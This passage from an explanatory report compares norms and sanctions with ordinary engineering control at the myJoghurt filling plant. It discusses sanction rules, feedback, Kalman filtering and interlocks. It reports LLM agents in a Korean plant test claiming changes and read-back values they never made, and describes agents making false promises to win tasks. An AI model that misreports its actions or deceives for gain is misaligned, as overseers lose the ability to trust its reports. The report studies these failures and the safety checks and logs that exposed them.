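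Finally, a troll breaks the norm for the sake of the sanction. For example, a car owner always drives above the speed limit to show that he is rich enough to ignore the law. The institution sanctions him but doesn't treat his violations as a reason to change the speed limit. It may need to change the sanction, though, because a larger fine would make his display more impressive.

To tell these cases apart, the institution asks for the agent's reasons and compares them with the evidence. A justification is a reason for having broken the norm on purpose, while an excuse explains why the agent could not have complied. Either must be relevant, fit the agent's account of what happened and not contradict reliable evidence. The institution then works through the possibilities in order:

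1. It checks whether a norm applied and whether the agent broke it. If information is missing or inconsistent, it tries to complete the record and checks again.
2. If the agent has a valid justification and the enforcement policy allows a waiver, the case is an exception.
3. If the agent has a valid excuse, the violation was unintentional. The agent usually receives a milder response, and the institution looks for ways to make the norm clearer.
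4. If the agent publicly declared the violation, explained it as a protest and accepts the sanction, the case is civil disobedience.
5. If the agent publicised the violation, gives no reasons, shows signs such as boasting and appears to want the sanction, it is a troll.
6. Every other violation is direct disobedience.

The last step is harsh on agents that can't prove their excuse. A careful valve agent whose valve was clogged has a true excuse, but without a record of the clog it is put in the same category as the speeding taxi. A designer could add a category for unexplained violations and respond to them mildly until more evidence arrives.

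Slavkovik and colleagues did not test their conceptual proposal empirically. They argue that they would have learned no more about its weaknesses from a toy system with a narrow task than they did from analysis. They acknowledge that they assume the institution is infallible, and they leave the right to contest its decisions for future work. A valve agent wrongly sanctioned for a good bottle, for example, has no violation to justify or excuse, so it needs a way to dispute the report.

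### Checking excuses

Slavkovik and colleagues cite a 2009 classification by Boella and three co-authors that divides excuses into five categories, all of which could arise at the filling station. The valve agent might say that nobody told it the liquid had changed, that the valve was clogged, that another norm required it to work faster, that it misunderstood what counts as a full bottle, or that every other agent overfills too. The operator would probably accept a clog more readily than the excuse that others overfill, but any of the five could be false.

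Checking an excuse is a second round of monitoring, with its own errors. Suppose the valve agent offers an excuse after every report. If the operator accepts 60% of excuses at random, it has to raise the sanction from 8.8 to 22 when it rejects one, to keep the agent careful. A careful agent's average loss stays the same, as it does when fewer bottles are checked.

Suppose the operator inspects the valve and the agent's records, and accepts 80% of a careful agent's excuses but only 20% of a careless agent's. A sanction of 8.5 is then enough, and the careful agent's average loss falls from about 1.2 per bottle to 0.23. Hearing excuses can therefore make enforcement fairer and slightly more effective if the operator can tell good excuses from bad ones. The operator should buy a better sensor instead if it costs less than the inspection.

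When people judge an excuse, they consider more than whether it is true. Nardin and colleagues cite experiments by Petersen and others in which the seriousness of an offence determined how severely people wanted to punish it, but the offender's value to them influenced whether they preferred to punish or rehabilitate. John's willingness to forgive Mary fits this pattern.

Others may rely less on an agent even when they excuse its violation. John had to look after his mother and found George to replace him, so his neighbours have good reason to praise him. Yet Nardin and colleagues list a response in which Joseph and Mary accept that John's behaviour was justified but avoid forming another coalition with him. Similarly, a plant operator might waive the sanctions on an agent whose valve keeps clogging, but send urgent orders to another station.

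## How do sanctions steer the agents of an automated filling plant?

The bottling station in the earlier examples belongs to myJoghurt, a demonstration plant that German universities share for research. Its physical core is in a laboratory in Garching, near Munich. According to *Hybrid Process Model (HPM)*, a page from EFFRA, a European association for manufacturing research, the installation has a logistics part and a process part. In the logistics part, a grid of conveyors and switches moves the bottles, and a five-axis robot handles them. In the process part, a workstation heats or circulates a liquid and pumps it to one of two filling stations, which fill bottles with the liquid and synthetic granules.

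According to *Intelligent Production Systems* by the Technical University of Munich (TUM), the university set up the demonstrator with five German institutes in 2014 to show that software agents could link production sites in different places without manual direction. TUM calls producing real yogurt "ultimately not necessary" because the flow of information between the sites matters more. A successful demonstration would therefore show that the agents can coordinate, but not how accurately they fill bottles.

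### The path of an order

In the version that Yan and colleagues programmed in 2024, an order passes through four kinds of agent. Suppose a customer wants 500 ml of milk. The bottle agent sends the type and amount of liquid to the plant agent. The plant agent negotiates with the unit agents, each of which runs a filling station, and gives the order to an available one. The valve agent at that station then decides how long to hold the valve open. The valve and the container of milk are programmed as artifacts, which are tools that agents use and that have no goals of their own.

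If the tolerance is 10 ml and the milk flows at 50 ml per second, the valve agent misses the permitted range when it closes the valve more than 0.2 seconds too early or too late. The lecture slides *How to use Knowledge and Learning in Multi Agent Systems* (Vogel-Heuser, 2021) give response times of 10 milliseconds to one second for controlling machinery at this level. Vogel-Heuser, who heads the Munich institute behind myJoghurt, concludes that such agents have limited time to negotiate, and that designers have to restrict what the agents may do to keep the plant dependable. The sanctions in myJoghurt come after a bottle is completed, so they can improve only later bottles.

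### Honest mistakes and false promises

*Increasing Robustness of Agents' Decision-Making in Production Automation using Sanctioning* (Land, Nardin and Vogel-Heuser, 2023) proposes using sanctions in this plant in response to two problems. An agent's beliefs can drift from the state of the machine it represents, and its own goals can conflict with those of the plant.

In one of Vogel-Heuser's examples, a sensor fails on a conveyor that sorts workpieces. An agent can then calculate from the belt's speed when a workpiece should reach the pusher, but the speed it believes may be out of date. The error in position is the distance travelled multiplied by the relative error in speed. If the workpiece has to travel 100 mm and the belt runs 5% slower than the agent believes, the workpiece is still 5 mm short when the pusher moves. Vogel-Heuser suggests slowing the belt near the pusher, and allows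 the calculation only if the previous sensor on the belt still works.

A wrong belief can also send an order to a slower station when stations compete for orders. Suppose the plant agent gives each order to the station that promises to fill the bottle fastest. Station A believes its flow is 50 ml/s and promises to fill 500 ml in 10 seconds, but its true flow is 45 ml/s and the job takes 11.1 seconds. Station B correctly believes its flow is 48 ml/s and promises 10.4 seconds. Station A gets the order, although station B would have finished sooner.

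Land and colleagues point out that such a misestimate may be intentional. A station with a conflicting goal, such as their example "get all tasks", has a reason to promise 10 seconds even if it has calculated that it needs 11.1. The plant agent receives the same false promise whether the error is accidental or deliberate, but the remedies differ. Correcting the estimate helps only when the error is accidental. A station that deliberately gives a false time will stop only if it loses something that serves its goal, such as future orders.

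According to the abstract of their 2023 paper, Land and colleagues integrated a sanctioning approach into a plant with a process part and a logistics part, but the abstract gives no measurements of the effect. Yan and colleagues set out the rules in more detail in their 2024 version.

### From a fill level to a sanction

The unit agent is formally obliged to fill each bottle correctly, and the valve agent works for it much like a subcontractor. If a bottle is filled incorrectly, the unit agent can sanction the valve agent, and the plant agent can sanction the unit agent. The valve agent only carries out sanctions and does not detect or evaluate violations. No agent sanctions the plant agent.

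*A Normative Agent-Centric Approach to Regulate Manufacturing Process* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, slides, October 2024) shows the code for these norms. The obligation to fill a bottle fails as soon as the unit agent receives a level reading outside the range. This works because the reading arrives when the bottle is complete. A reading taken halfway through would count as a violation, since every bottle is underfull then.

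After each bottle, the unit agent has to update two sets of figures. The deviation factor describes the bottle by its polarity, which is negative for a violation and positive for compliance, and its magnitude, which is how far the level is from the expected one. The learning factor describes the valve agent's history, including its image, how often it commits violations and how well earlier sanctions worked.

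The program attaches the sanctions to this duty to update the figures, not to the duty to fill the bottle. If the update shows a violation, the program counts the duty to update as unfulfilled, which triggers the sanction rules. This is convenient, but it makes the records misleading, because a unit agent that has kept its figures up to date still has an unfulfilled obligation recorded for every bad bottle. Anyone who later used those records to judge the agent would need to know why.

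The plant also records the magnitude of each violation, but its sanction rules make little use of it. The code for the cleaning sanction checks only how many violations have occurred in a row, so a bottle 1 ml outside the range counts as much towards a cleaning as an empty one. The magnitude may affect how far the valve agent adjusts its estimate, but it doesn't determine which sanction applies. The plant has no controller to measure how well earlier sanctions worked and no legislator to change a rule that fails.

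### The five sanctions

The paper lists five sanctions, two for the valve agent and three for the unit agent:

| Sanction | Applied by | Target | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: correct the estimated flow rate | Unit agent | Valve agent | Image below a threshold |
| S2: start the self-cleaning procedure | Unit agent | Valve agent | Three violations in a row |
| S3: adjust the unit agent's image | Plant agent | Unit agent | Image below a threshold |
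| S4: disregard the unit agent for later orders | Plant agent | Unit agent | Five violations in a row |
| S5: require a manual repair of the station | Plant agent | Unit agent | Five violations in a row |

Yan and colleagues class all five as negative sanctions, intended to punish misbehaviour, but some would hardly deter the agent. Correcting an estimate does the valve agent no harm, so an agent that prefers speed to accuracy has no reason to take more care. Cleaning takes time, which matters only to an agent that loses something by waiting. Exclusion from later orders is the one sanction that a station with the goal "get all tasks" would clearly want to avoid.

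The image sanction is circular, because a low image triggers it and it then changes the image. If the plant agent responds to a low image by lowering it further, the station needs a longer run of good bottles to recover. The effect on the station is also unclear. Yan and colleagues describe a plant agent that assigns orders by availability, so a station with a poor image loses no work unless the plant agent also considers image. The station may never learn that it has been sanctioned, since its image is stored in the plant agent's memory.

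The same condition triggers both exclusion and repair, but Yan and colleagues describe exclusion as permanent. Even after a technician repaired the station, it would receive no orders unless someone added a rule to readmit it. The laboratory in Garching has two filling stations, so permanently excluding one would leave the other to fill every bottle.

The paper's text and table are inconsistent about which agent applies which sanction. According to the text, the plant agent applies S2 and S3 to itself by updating its image of a unit agent or no longer considering that agent for later orders. In the table, these sanctions are S3 and S4, while S2 is the cleaning that the unit agent orders. The October slides by Yan and colleagues also describe the plant agent adjusting images and removing stations, so the numbers in the text are probably a mistake. The text also assigns S5 to someone outside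 the system, such as a human operator.

The versions also differ on when the unit agent orders a cleaning. Three violations in a row are enough in the table and in the code on the slides, but the text requires the valve agent's image to fall below a threshold first, as it does for a correction. Under the text's version, a valve agent with an excellent record might spoil three bottles in a row without its image falling far enough for any sanction.

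### Five bottles

In a hypothetical example of how these rules might work together, the target is 500 ml and the tolerance is 10 ml, so any volume from 490 to 510 ml is acceptable. The valve agent believes the flow is 50 ml/s and opens the valve for 10 seconds. But residue has slowed the flow to 47 ml/s, so the bottle receives 470 ml.

The unit agent records a violation with a magnitude of 30 ml and updates the valve agent's image. Yan and colleagues don't give a formula for the image, so suppose it starts at 1 and moves a fifth of the way towards 0 after each bad bottle and towards 1 after each good one. This violation then lowers it to 0.8. If the threshold is 0.9, the unit agent immediately tells the valve agent to correct its estimate. If the threshold is 0.7, it waits for another bad bottle, which would lower the image to 0.64. The lower threshold keeps a single false reading from triggering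 a correction, but if the reading was right, a second bottle is underfilled before the unit agent responds.

Suppose the threshold is 0.9. The valve agent divides 470 ml by 10 seconds and corrects its flow estimate to 47 ml/s. If the flow stays at that rate, the agent opens the valve for 10.64 seconds, the next bottle receives 500 ml, and the count of consecutive violations returns to zero.

But residue may go on building up. Suppose the flow falls by another 2 ml/s before each of the next two bottles:

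| Bottle | Believed flow (ml/s) | True flow (ml/s) | Valve open (s) | Level (ml) | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 47 | 10.0 | 470 | Correct the estimate |
| 2 | 47 | 45 | 10.6 | 479 | Correct the estimate |
| 3 | 45 | 43 | 11.1 | 478 | Clean the valve |

Each correction is accurate for the bottle that prompted it, but the flow has fallen again by the next one. This method works only if the flow falls by no more than 2% from one bottle to the next, because a larger fall takes the level below 490 ml. Here the flow falls by more than 4% each time. The third violation in a row therefore leads to a different response, which is sensible because errors in the valve agent's arithmetic did not cause the violations.

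If the cleaning restores the flow to 50 ml/s and the valve agent also resets its estimate to 50, the fourth bottle receives 500 ml and the episode ends. The published rules don't include resetting the estimate. The unit agent orders a correction after fewer than three violations in a row and a cleaning after three or more, but never both. Unless the valve agent accounts for the cleaning by itself, it still believes that the flow is 45 ml/s. It then holds the valve open for 11.1 seconds and puts 556 ml into the fourth bottle, or as much as the bottle can hold.

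This is the fourth violation in a row, so the unit agent orders another cleaning of the valve, which is already clean. The fifth bottle also receives 556 ml. The plant agent then excludes the station and calls for a technician, who finds nothing wrong with the valve.

A designer could prevent this by making the cleaning procedure reset the estimate, or by ordering a correction after every violation, including those that also lead to a cleaning. Yan and colleagues' valve agent considers clogging when it estimates the flow, so it might avoid the problem without either change, but the rules alone don't guarantee that.

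Exclusion and repair make more sense when neither correction nor cleaning can help. If a worn part makes the flow jump unpredictably between 42 and 50 ml/s, the flow rate for one bottle is a poor predictor of the rate for the next. Sending orders to the other station then saves milk while a technician replaces the part. But a worn valve that always delivers 43 ml/s can fill every bottle correctly once the valve agent's estimate matches that rate. The rules could still exclude its station, because they stop correcting the estimate after the third violation.

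### Counts and readings that mislead

Only consecutive violations count toward cleaning and exclusion. A station that repeatedly spoils two bottles and then fills one correctly spoils two-thirds of its bottles without ever qualifying for a cleaning. Its image would be poor, but a poor image leads only to corrections and further changes to the image. A rule based on the share of bad bottles among the last ten or twenty would catch this station.

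An advantage of counting runs is that it rarely penalises a careful agent. In the compliance example, a bottle missed the range 10% of the time with care and 50% of the time without. If the bottles are independent and sanctions do not change these rates, the careful agent takes about 1,110 bottles on average to produce three bad ones in a row, and the careless agent takes 14. For five in a row, the averages are about 111,000 and 62.

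False alarms shorten these intervals. With the sensor from that example, which reports 90% of bad bottles and 5% of good ones, the careful agent gets five reports in a row after about 26,000 bottles on average, or about 26 days at 1,000 bottles a day. That rate might be tolerable for a temporary suspension, but it is high for a permanent exclusion in a plant with two stations.

A sensor that is consistently wrong can do more damage than one that makes occasional mistakes. Suppose the valve works perfectly, the estimate of 50 ml/s is correct, and the level sensor has drifted so that it reads 30 ml too low. A bottle with exactly 500 ml appears to contain 470 ml. The unit agent orders a correction, and the valve agent lowers its estimate to 47 ml/s. The next bottle receives 532 ml, which the sensor reads as 502 ml. The violations stop, the valve agent's image recovers, and every later bottle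 is overfull.

The agents cannot discover this from the level sensor, because they also rely on it to confirm that the correction worked. The operator would need an independent check, such as weighing an occasional bottle. In myJoghurt, the plant might also detect the error by comparing the drop in the container's level with the amount of milk that supposedly reached the bottles.

The fill-level norm also fails to deter intentional misestimates, because it doesn't cover promises. A station can win an order by promising to finish in 10 seconds, then hold the valve open for the 11.1 seconds it needs and deliver a correctly filled bottle. It has violated no norm, so none of the five sanctions applies. Yan and colleagues' rules therefore work much better against the drifting beliefs described by Land and colleagues than against false promises.

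The plant would need a second norm for late bottles, such as an obligation to finish within half a second of the promised time. The plant agent could count late bottles as it counts bad ones, and the threat of exclusion would then matter to a station with the goal "get all tasks", since an excluded station gets no more orders. Suppose two equally fast stations would share the orders evenly if both were honest, but a station that lies wins every order until the plant agent excludes it after five late bottles. The station would win five orders by lying and half of all the orders still to come by being honest, so it does better by being honest if it expects the plant to receive more than ten further orders.

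This threat would be weaker, however, if only consecutive violations counted. The station could make four false promises, keep its fifth promise and start again, so it would never have five late bottles in a row. It would win nearly every order while breaking its promise on most of them.

### Tests on the plant

Yan and colleagues implemented the filling case in software and published the code, but their 2024 paper contains no performance measurements. They don't report how many bottles missed the range or whether the sanctions reduced that number. They list an experiment on the actual plant as future work.

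The paper acknowledges that executors might not always be as obedient as the program assumes. Obedience is a reasonable assumption for a valve agent with a wrong estimate, which has no reason to refuse a correction. It is less plausible for a station that lies to win orders. Such a station would presumably also postpone a cleaning if it would lose orders to other stations in the meantime.

In the October 2024 slides, Yan and colleagues justified the approach by arguing that existing manufacturing systems require designers to prescribe a response to every situation in advance and people to step in when something unexpected happens. Both problems still apply to the filling case, because its designers chose the limits of three and five violations in advance and its last sanction is a call to a technician.

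Research since then has moved towards changing the rules at runtime. *A Regulation Adaptation Model for Multi-Agent Systems* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2025) presented a prototype in which an agent can redesign a norm after repeated failures to fulfil orders, but it gave no results from the filling plant. Yan still listed validation with manufacturing case studies as planned work in a summary of her doctoral research, *Self-Adaptive Regulation Mechanisms for a Trustworthy and Sustainable Industry of the Future* (2025). In March 2026, Yan and colleagues presented a prototype that controls a different process, the skateboard assembly line of a laboratory at the University of São Paulo, but they gave no performance figures for it.

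The benefit of the five sanctions in myJoghurt is therefore still unmeasured. A useful experiment would introduce known faults, such as a clogged valve or a drifting level sensor, and run the same orders with and without the sanctions. It would have to count unnecessary cleanings and wrongly excluded stations as well as bad bottles, since a plant could reduce bad bottles simply by excluding stations too readily.

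## When are norms better than ordinary engineering control?

A clogged valve may not call for sanctions. Control engineers were coping with worn equipment and noisy sensors long before software agents existed. They use measurements, models and automatic cut-offs, and their designs contain no statement of what a component ought to do.

### A filling valve without norms

The basic method of engineering control is feedback. A controller measures the result, compares it with the target, and changes its next action to reduce the difference. The most common industrial version is the PID (proportional, integral, derivative) controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated error, and the error's rate of change. According to the survey *Multi-Agent Model Predictive Control* (2009), a PID controller does not always need a model of the process. The engineer still has to know which direction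 an adjustment moves the result, and roughly how far.

The filling station can use feedback to correct its estimate of the flow. Suppose again that the target is 500 ml and the tolerance is 10 ml. The station's estimate is 50 ml/s, but residue has slowed the actual flow to 47 ml/s. After each bottle, a simple program divides the measured level by the opening time and moves the estimate halfway to the result.

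| Bottle | Estimated flow (ml/s) | Valve open (s) | Level (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10.00 | 470 |
| 2 | 48.5 | 10.31 | 484.5 |
| 3 | 47.75 | 10.47 | 492 |
| 4 | 47.38 | 10.55 | 496 |

The third bottle is within the range, and the program has no norm, no record of violations and no image of anyone. Its rule is:

**new estimate = old estimate + α × (measured flow − old estimate)**

Here α is 0.5. Each bottle multiplies the error in the estimate by 1 − α, so the error shrinks towards zero for any α between 0 and 2. Above 2, every correction overshoots by more than the error it corrects, and the levels swing further from the target with each bottle. For values between 0 and 2, convergence is mathematically guaranteed if the flow is steady and the sensor is correct, but the first two bottles are still underfull.

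The correction that myJoghurt's unit agent orders corresponds to an α of 1, which fills the second bottle correctly but relies fully on every sensor reading. Suppose the estimate is correct but the sensor reads 15 ml too low once. The next bottle then receives about 515 ml with an α of 1, which is outside the range, and about 508 ml with an α of 0.5, which is within it.

Recursive estimation is a more careful way of choosing α. The best-known method, the Kalman filter, keeps track of how uncertain the current estimate is and compares this with the uncertainty of the sensor:

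**α = variance of the estimate / (variance of the estimate + variance of the measurement)**

Moving the estimate halfway to the new reading is therefore right when the estimate and the sensor are considered equally reliable. After a cleaning, the old estimate is nearly useless, so α rises towards 1 and the new estimate depends almost entirely on the next reading. The first bottle after the cleaning could still overflow, but the second would not, because the filter corrects its estimate after every bottle. The sanction rules at myJoghurt could leave the old estimate in place.

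The filter needs the variances of both kinds of error and a model of how the flow changes between bottles. If the model is linear and the variances are right, no other linear method has a smaller average squared error. If the variances are wrong, the filter can underestimate the error in a bad estimate and start to give good readings almost no weight.

The halfway rule uses the wrong model when residue keeps building up, because it assumes that the flow has settled. Its estimate therefore lags behind the falling flow. If the flow falls from 47 to 45 and then 43 ml/s, as in the earlier example, the rule produces bottles of 470, 464 and 460 ml, which is worse than the 470, 479 and 478 ml from correcting the estimate fully each time. An estimator that also tracks the rate of decline can predict the next flow and remove most of the lag, but it can't unclog the valve.

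### Planning ahead and working around faulty sensors

To decide when to clean, a controller must look further ahead than the next bottle. A model predictive controller uses a model to predict the results of different sequences of actions, chooses the best sequence that respects the limits, carries out only its first step, and then repeats the calculation with new measurements. It could schedule a cleaning for a quiet period before the valve becomes too slow.

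The limits can be probabilistic. An engineer might require each bottle to have at least a 95% chance of being within the range, which NPL(s) cannot express directly. If the errors in the fill level follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 ml, aiming at 500 ml meets the requirement. If the standard deviation is 8 ml, even the best opening time puts only 79% of bottles within the range, so the engineer must have given the controller a fallback, such as cleaning the valve or refusing the order.

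The 95% is only as reliable as the model and the assumed distribution of errors. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) compared controllers on a simulated column that separates a mixture into two products. Under normal operating conditions, model predictive control beat a carefully tuned PID controller in all five test scenarios and reduced the total error from 0.836 to 0.122. But its model was a linear approximation, and no single tuning worked well both under normal conditions and far from them.

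Models can also help when a sensor fails. The traditional remedy is to install spares. If each of three level sensors is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the others, a majority is wrong at most about 0.7% of the time. With only two sensors, a disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong, and three sensors that share a calibration error will agree on the wrong level.

In *Agent oriented software-development for networked embedded systems*, Wannagat and Vogel-Heuser (2008) replaced the spare sensor with a calculation. Each agent has a network of formulas that link the plant's sensors. It finds a faulty sensor by comparing the readings with the calculated values, then uses the calculated value instead. The calculated value is usually less precise, so the agent rates it by multiplying the source sensor's quality value by the formula's quality factor. For example, a value calculated from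 a sensor of quality 0.9 through a formula with a factor of 0.8 has a quality of 0.72. The agent takes this quality into account when it plans its actions.

Wannagat and Vogel-Heuser applied the method to a sorting machine and to an industrial press that makes fibreboard. The press has up to 80 frames, each with its own cylinders. If one frame loses pressure, the agents raise the pressure in its neighbours so the board still gets enough. The process has to stop when no option lies within the limits. They argue that an ordinary controller would stop sooner because its limits are fixed in advance and must allow for the worst case. They give no figures for how much longer the press would run.

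These agents have goals, models and freedom to choose, but no norms or sanctions. They all serve one plant, so the design needs no way to persuade them.

### Is a correction a sanction?

The halfway rule does nearly the same thing as "adjust the estimated flow rate", the first of the five sanctions at myJoghurt. There is a reasonable case for calling this adjustment a sanction, because it fits the definition and Yan and colleagues say it guides the valve agent, which is a recognised purpose of sanctions. The unit agent sends it as a message to the valve agent, a separate program that a different programmer might have written to ignore such messages. The violation also goes on the valve agent's record and counts towards harsher measures.

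The argument against calling the halfway rule a sanction is that it does the same arithmetic without addressing anyone. An automatic response to an unwanted result is not always a sanction. For example, a thermostat turns on the heat when a room is cold, but it isn't sanctioning the room.

In practice, feedback responds to every error, whereas a sanction for violations applies only when a bottle falls outside the range. The third bottle in the table is 8 ml short but acceptable, so it would not trigger a sanction. If the flow then fell by another 0.5%, the next bottle would miss the range under the sanction alone. The halfway rule would already have moved the level to about 496 ml, so the next bottle would stay well within the range.

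One test for telling a sanction from ordinary feedback is whether the agent would act differently if it expected the response. A station that wants orders will choose differently if it expects to lose future ones, whereas expecting a correction changes nothing for a valve agent with an honest but wrong estimate. By this test, the correction is feedback, and the normative part of the design is the record of the correction and the threat of stronger sanctions.

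*Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) similarly distinguishes inadvertent violations, which don't benefit the violator, from strategic ones, which do. In both cases the agents monitor each other. For inadvertent violations, the paper describes a mechanism under which all actions are monitored and no violations occur. For strategic violations, it proves that no equilibrium has perfect enforcement, probably because if nobody broke the norm, monitoring would catch nothing, agents would stop spending resources on it, and breaking the norm would become worthwhile again.

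### What feedback leaves open

Feedback control corrects only the error that the sensor reports, which is a problem if the sensor belongs to someone who gains by misreporting. Suppose an outside contractor runs the filling station, buys the milk at 1 cent per 10 ml, and reports the fill levels. The contractor can save 2 cents a bottle by putting in 480 ml and reporting 500. The reported error is then zero, so the halfway rule never makes a correction.

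An engineer would reply that the operator should weigh the bottles itself. If it pays by weight, at a price that at least covers the cost of the milk, the contractor gains nothing by underfilling. This requires a scale that the contractor can't tamper with, but no norm.

Outside measurement also deals with much of the lying about speed that worried Land and colleagues. In the earlier example, station A promised to fill a bottle in 10 seconds and took 11.1, while station B promised 10.4 and kept its promise. Suppose the plant agent times each job and moves its own estimate halfway to the result. After one order, its estimate for station A is 10.55 seconds, which is slower than station B's 10.4, so the next order goes to station B and the false promise has won station A only one order.

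However, a clock measures only the past. If station A knows that its valve needs an hour's cleaning this afternoon, its earlier times won't show this, and it may still accept an urgent order. An engineer can use incentives to handle such private information. PNNL, a US national laboratory, describes heating and cooling systems in which each component has a self-interested agent that bids for electricity or cooling. A market sets the price, and each agent adjusts its consumption in response. Designers of such systems assume that agents will act selfishly and set the payment rules accordingly.

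Some payment rules even make honesty the best choice. If the plant gives an order to the station that asks the lowest price, and pays it the second-lowest price asked, a station whose cost is 6 gains nothing by asking 5 or 7. This rule works for a single order if the stations don't collude and they aim to maximize profit. A station programmed to "get all tasks" would ask a price of zero and win every time.

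At this point incentives and sanctions become hard to tell apart. Suppose weighing is expensive, so the operator weighs one bottle in 20 and deducts 40 cents for each short one it finds. The expected deduction is 2 cents per short bottle, which just cancels the contractor's saving. An engineer could call this an incentive and a norm designer could call it a fine, but the arithmetic is the same. The remaining difference is whether the contract forbids short bottles or only puts a price on them, like the price of crossing a red light in the earlier example. If it forbids them, the operator has grounds to do more than collect the money, such as ending the contract.

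A predictive controller can trade off conflicting goals, for instance by counting one bad bottle as five seconds of delay, but someone has to choose that number. Within one company, a manager can choose it. A dairy that cares about accuracy and a contractor that is paid for speed have no common manager, so they have to agree on a rule and on what happens when one of them breaks it. The contractor may also refuse to share the model of its station that the dairy's controller would need.

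Feedback also doesn't settle who is responsible for repairs, and it can even hide the need for them. As a valve wears out and its flow falls from 50 to 40 ml/s, a good estimator lengthens the opening time from 10 to 12.5 seconds and keeps every bottle within the range. The plant loses a fifth of its filling speed without violating the fill-level norm. An engineer would add an alarm at, say, 11 seconds, but the alarm doesn't determine who must call the technician, by when, or at whose expense. A norm can require the station's owner to repair the valve within 24 hours and, if the owner fails to, allow the operator to have it repaired and bill the owner.

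The case for ordinary engineering control is therefore strongest where one organisation owns the components, programs them and can measure what they do. Most of myJoghurt's filling problem meets these conditions. Norms become more useful as each condition fails, and they are hardest to replace where the parties have to assign duties to one another.

### Interlocks beneath the norms

Interlocks can handle failures that happen too fast for anyone to deliberate. An interlock automatically blocks an action or shuts equipment down when a dangerous condition arises, whatever the controller or agent has ordered. At the filling station, one interlock could keep the valve shut when no bottle is underneath, and another could close it when liquid reaches a switch near the rim.

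Wannagat and Vogel-Heuser kept agents out of the lowest level of control because of speed. An industrial controller repeats its cycle every few milliseconds, and agents can't negotiate over a failed sensor in that time. An overflow switch that acts within 10 milliseconds lets through at most another half a millilitre at a flow of 50 ml/s.

Agents that run on language models can be far slower. In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) used GPT-3.5, an early model, to control two small heaters while a fan cooled one of them. On the physical equipment, decisions took 34 seconds on average and sometimes more than a minute, partly because agents that checked proposals sent some back for revision. In 34 seconds an open valve would pour out 1.7 litres. The PID controller was also more accurate: its average error was 0.76 degrees, compared with 1.03 for the agents. Newer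 models are more capable, but preventing an overflow doesn't require a more capable model. In Vyas and Mercangöz's design, if the agents find no acceptable action within a fixed number of attempts, a cautious fallback program or a person takes over.

An interlock needs very little knowledge. It requires only a sensor for the dangerous condition, a safe state, and a device that can switch to that state, but it is only as reliable as these parts. Suppose 20 bottles a year would overflow without the interlock, and the overflow switch fails 1% of the times it is needed. The station can then expect one spill every five years. Adding a second switch that fails independently reduces this to one every 500 years, but if dried yogurt can jam both switches at once, spills will be much more frequent than that.

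Interlocks are a form of regimentation, and a plant can use them alongside enforcement, with each layer handling what the one below it cannot:

| Layer | Time to respond | Example at the filling station |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Milliseconds | Close the valve when liquid reaches the rim |
| Feedback | One bottle | Correct the opening time |
| Agents' decisions | Seconds to minutes | Assign orders and choose when to clean |
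| Norms and sanctions | Hours to weeks | Make the owner repair the valve; exclude a station that lies |

The upper layers must not be able to switch off the lower ones. A norm can forbid tampering with the overflow switch, but even an agent willing to pay the fine should be unable to disable it.

*Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a test of a fixed layer of checks on real equipment. Language models could change settings on a plant in South Korea that supplies very dry air to a test chamber, but every command went through the same program. The program checked that the agent was allowed to change that setting in that run, that the value was within the permitted range, that no person had recently intervened, and that the change was not too large or too soon after the last one. It then wrote the value, read it back and logged the result.

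The agents brought the humidity or temperature into the target band in 12 of 14 runs. The checking program refused 25 of their 61 commands: 15 involved a setting not allowed in that run, nine exceeded the limit on total change, and one had too large a step.

These refusals would be poor grounds for sanctions. Joo and Kim told the agents the goal but not which setting they could change, so the agents had to learn the limits by being refused. In 11 cases, a sanction would have penalised an agent for trying to change the chilled-water temperature, which the plant's own documentation recommends adjusting together with the permitted setting.

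The agents' reports were a more serious problem. In at least four of the 14 runs, an agent reported changes it had not made. One agent reported five changes during a period of more than three hours in which it issued no commands, and for four of them it included values it had supposedly read back. The checking program could not prevent this because it examined only commands, but its log exposed it. A norm of honest reporting would need a log like this, kept by something other than the agent.

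A fixed check can also interfere with good behaviour if its limits are too close to the agent's target. Rosenthal had a language model propose new targets for the distillation column every five minutes. For each proposal, a checking program copied the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and tested nine safety limits. If the proposal failed, the program kept the last target that had passed. In the main test it intervened 590 times, and in 534 of those cases the product specification lay exactly on a safety limit. The equivalent mistake at the filling station would be to allow levels up to 510 ml and set the overflow switch at 510 ml. The operator would have to change the permitted level or the switch setting before drawing any conclusions about the agent.

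Rosenthal also found that, without the check, the language model sometimes abandoned the product specification altogether. The check cut the accumulated error in the worst runs from about 11.5 to 0.77 but did not bring the column back to its target. A simpler fix, changing one line in the model's instructions, reduced the failure from six of ten runs to none. The check also had an advantage it would not have in a real plant, because its forecasts came from an exact copy of the column.

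### Changing the rules and the equipment together

The designer of a system with both norms and machinery can improve either. *A normative approach for resilient multiagent systems* (Mahala, Kafalı and colleagues, 2023) treats them as two layers of one system. The social layer contains norms between agents that represent different parties, and the technical layer contains the actions those agents can perform. A program called ReNo translates both into a model and calculates the probability that the system recovers from a failure in time.

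Mahala and colleagues give the example of two companies that make protective equipment for a hospital, one near a city and one further away. Each has promised the hospital at least 100 units, and a regulator forbids them to exceed set pollution levels. Either company can break these norms. The researchers asked how likely it was that, over seven steps, the system could always bring pollution from 180 parts per million or more down to 100 within five steps. They wanted a probability of at least 0.75, but the original design achieved 0.43.

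Giving the companies more time did not solve the problem, because none of their available actions reduced pollution enough. Mahala and colleagues then changed both layers. Each company promised the regulator that it would bring pollution down to 40 whenever the level rose above 90, and each gained a way to make equipment without adding pollution. The probability rose to 0.89.

They made both changes at once, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. The promise would presumably have achieved little without a cleaner method to carry it out. In a separate test, they changed only the norms. Doubling the amount both companies promised the hospital raised the probability of making 200 units in time, within the pollution limit, from 0.69 to 0.75.

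These figures illustrate a way to compare designs more than they measure how effective norms are. The model assumes that agents favour compliant actions, to a degree set by the designer, and it used random numbers for the probabilities of the actions' outcomes. It also leaves out fines. But the method fits the filling plant well, because a duty to repair the valve is useless without a technician, and a self-cleaning valve doesn't help if its owner never runs the cleaning.

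### Direct comparisons

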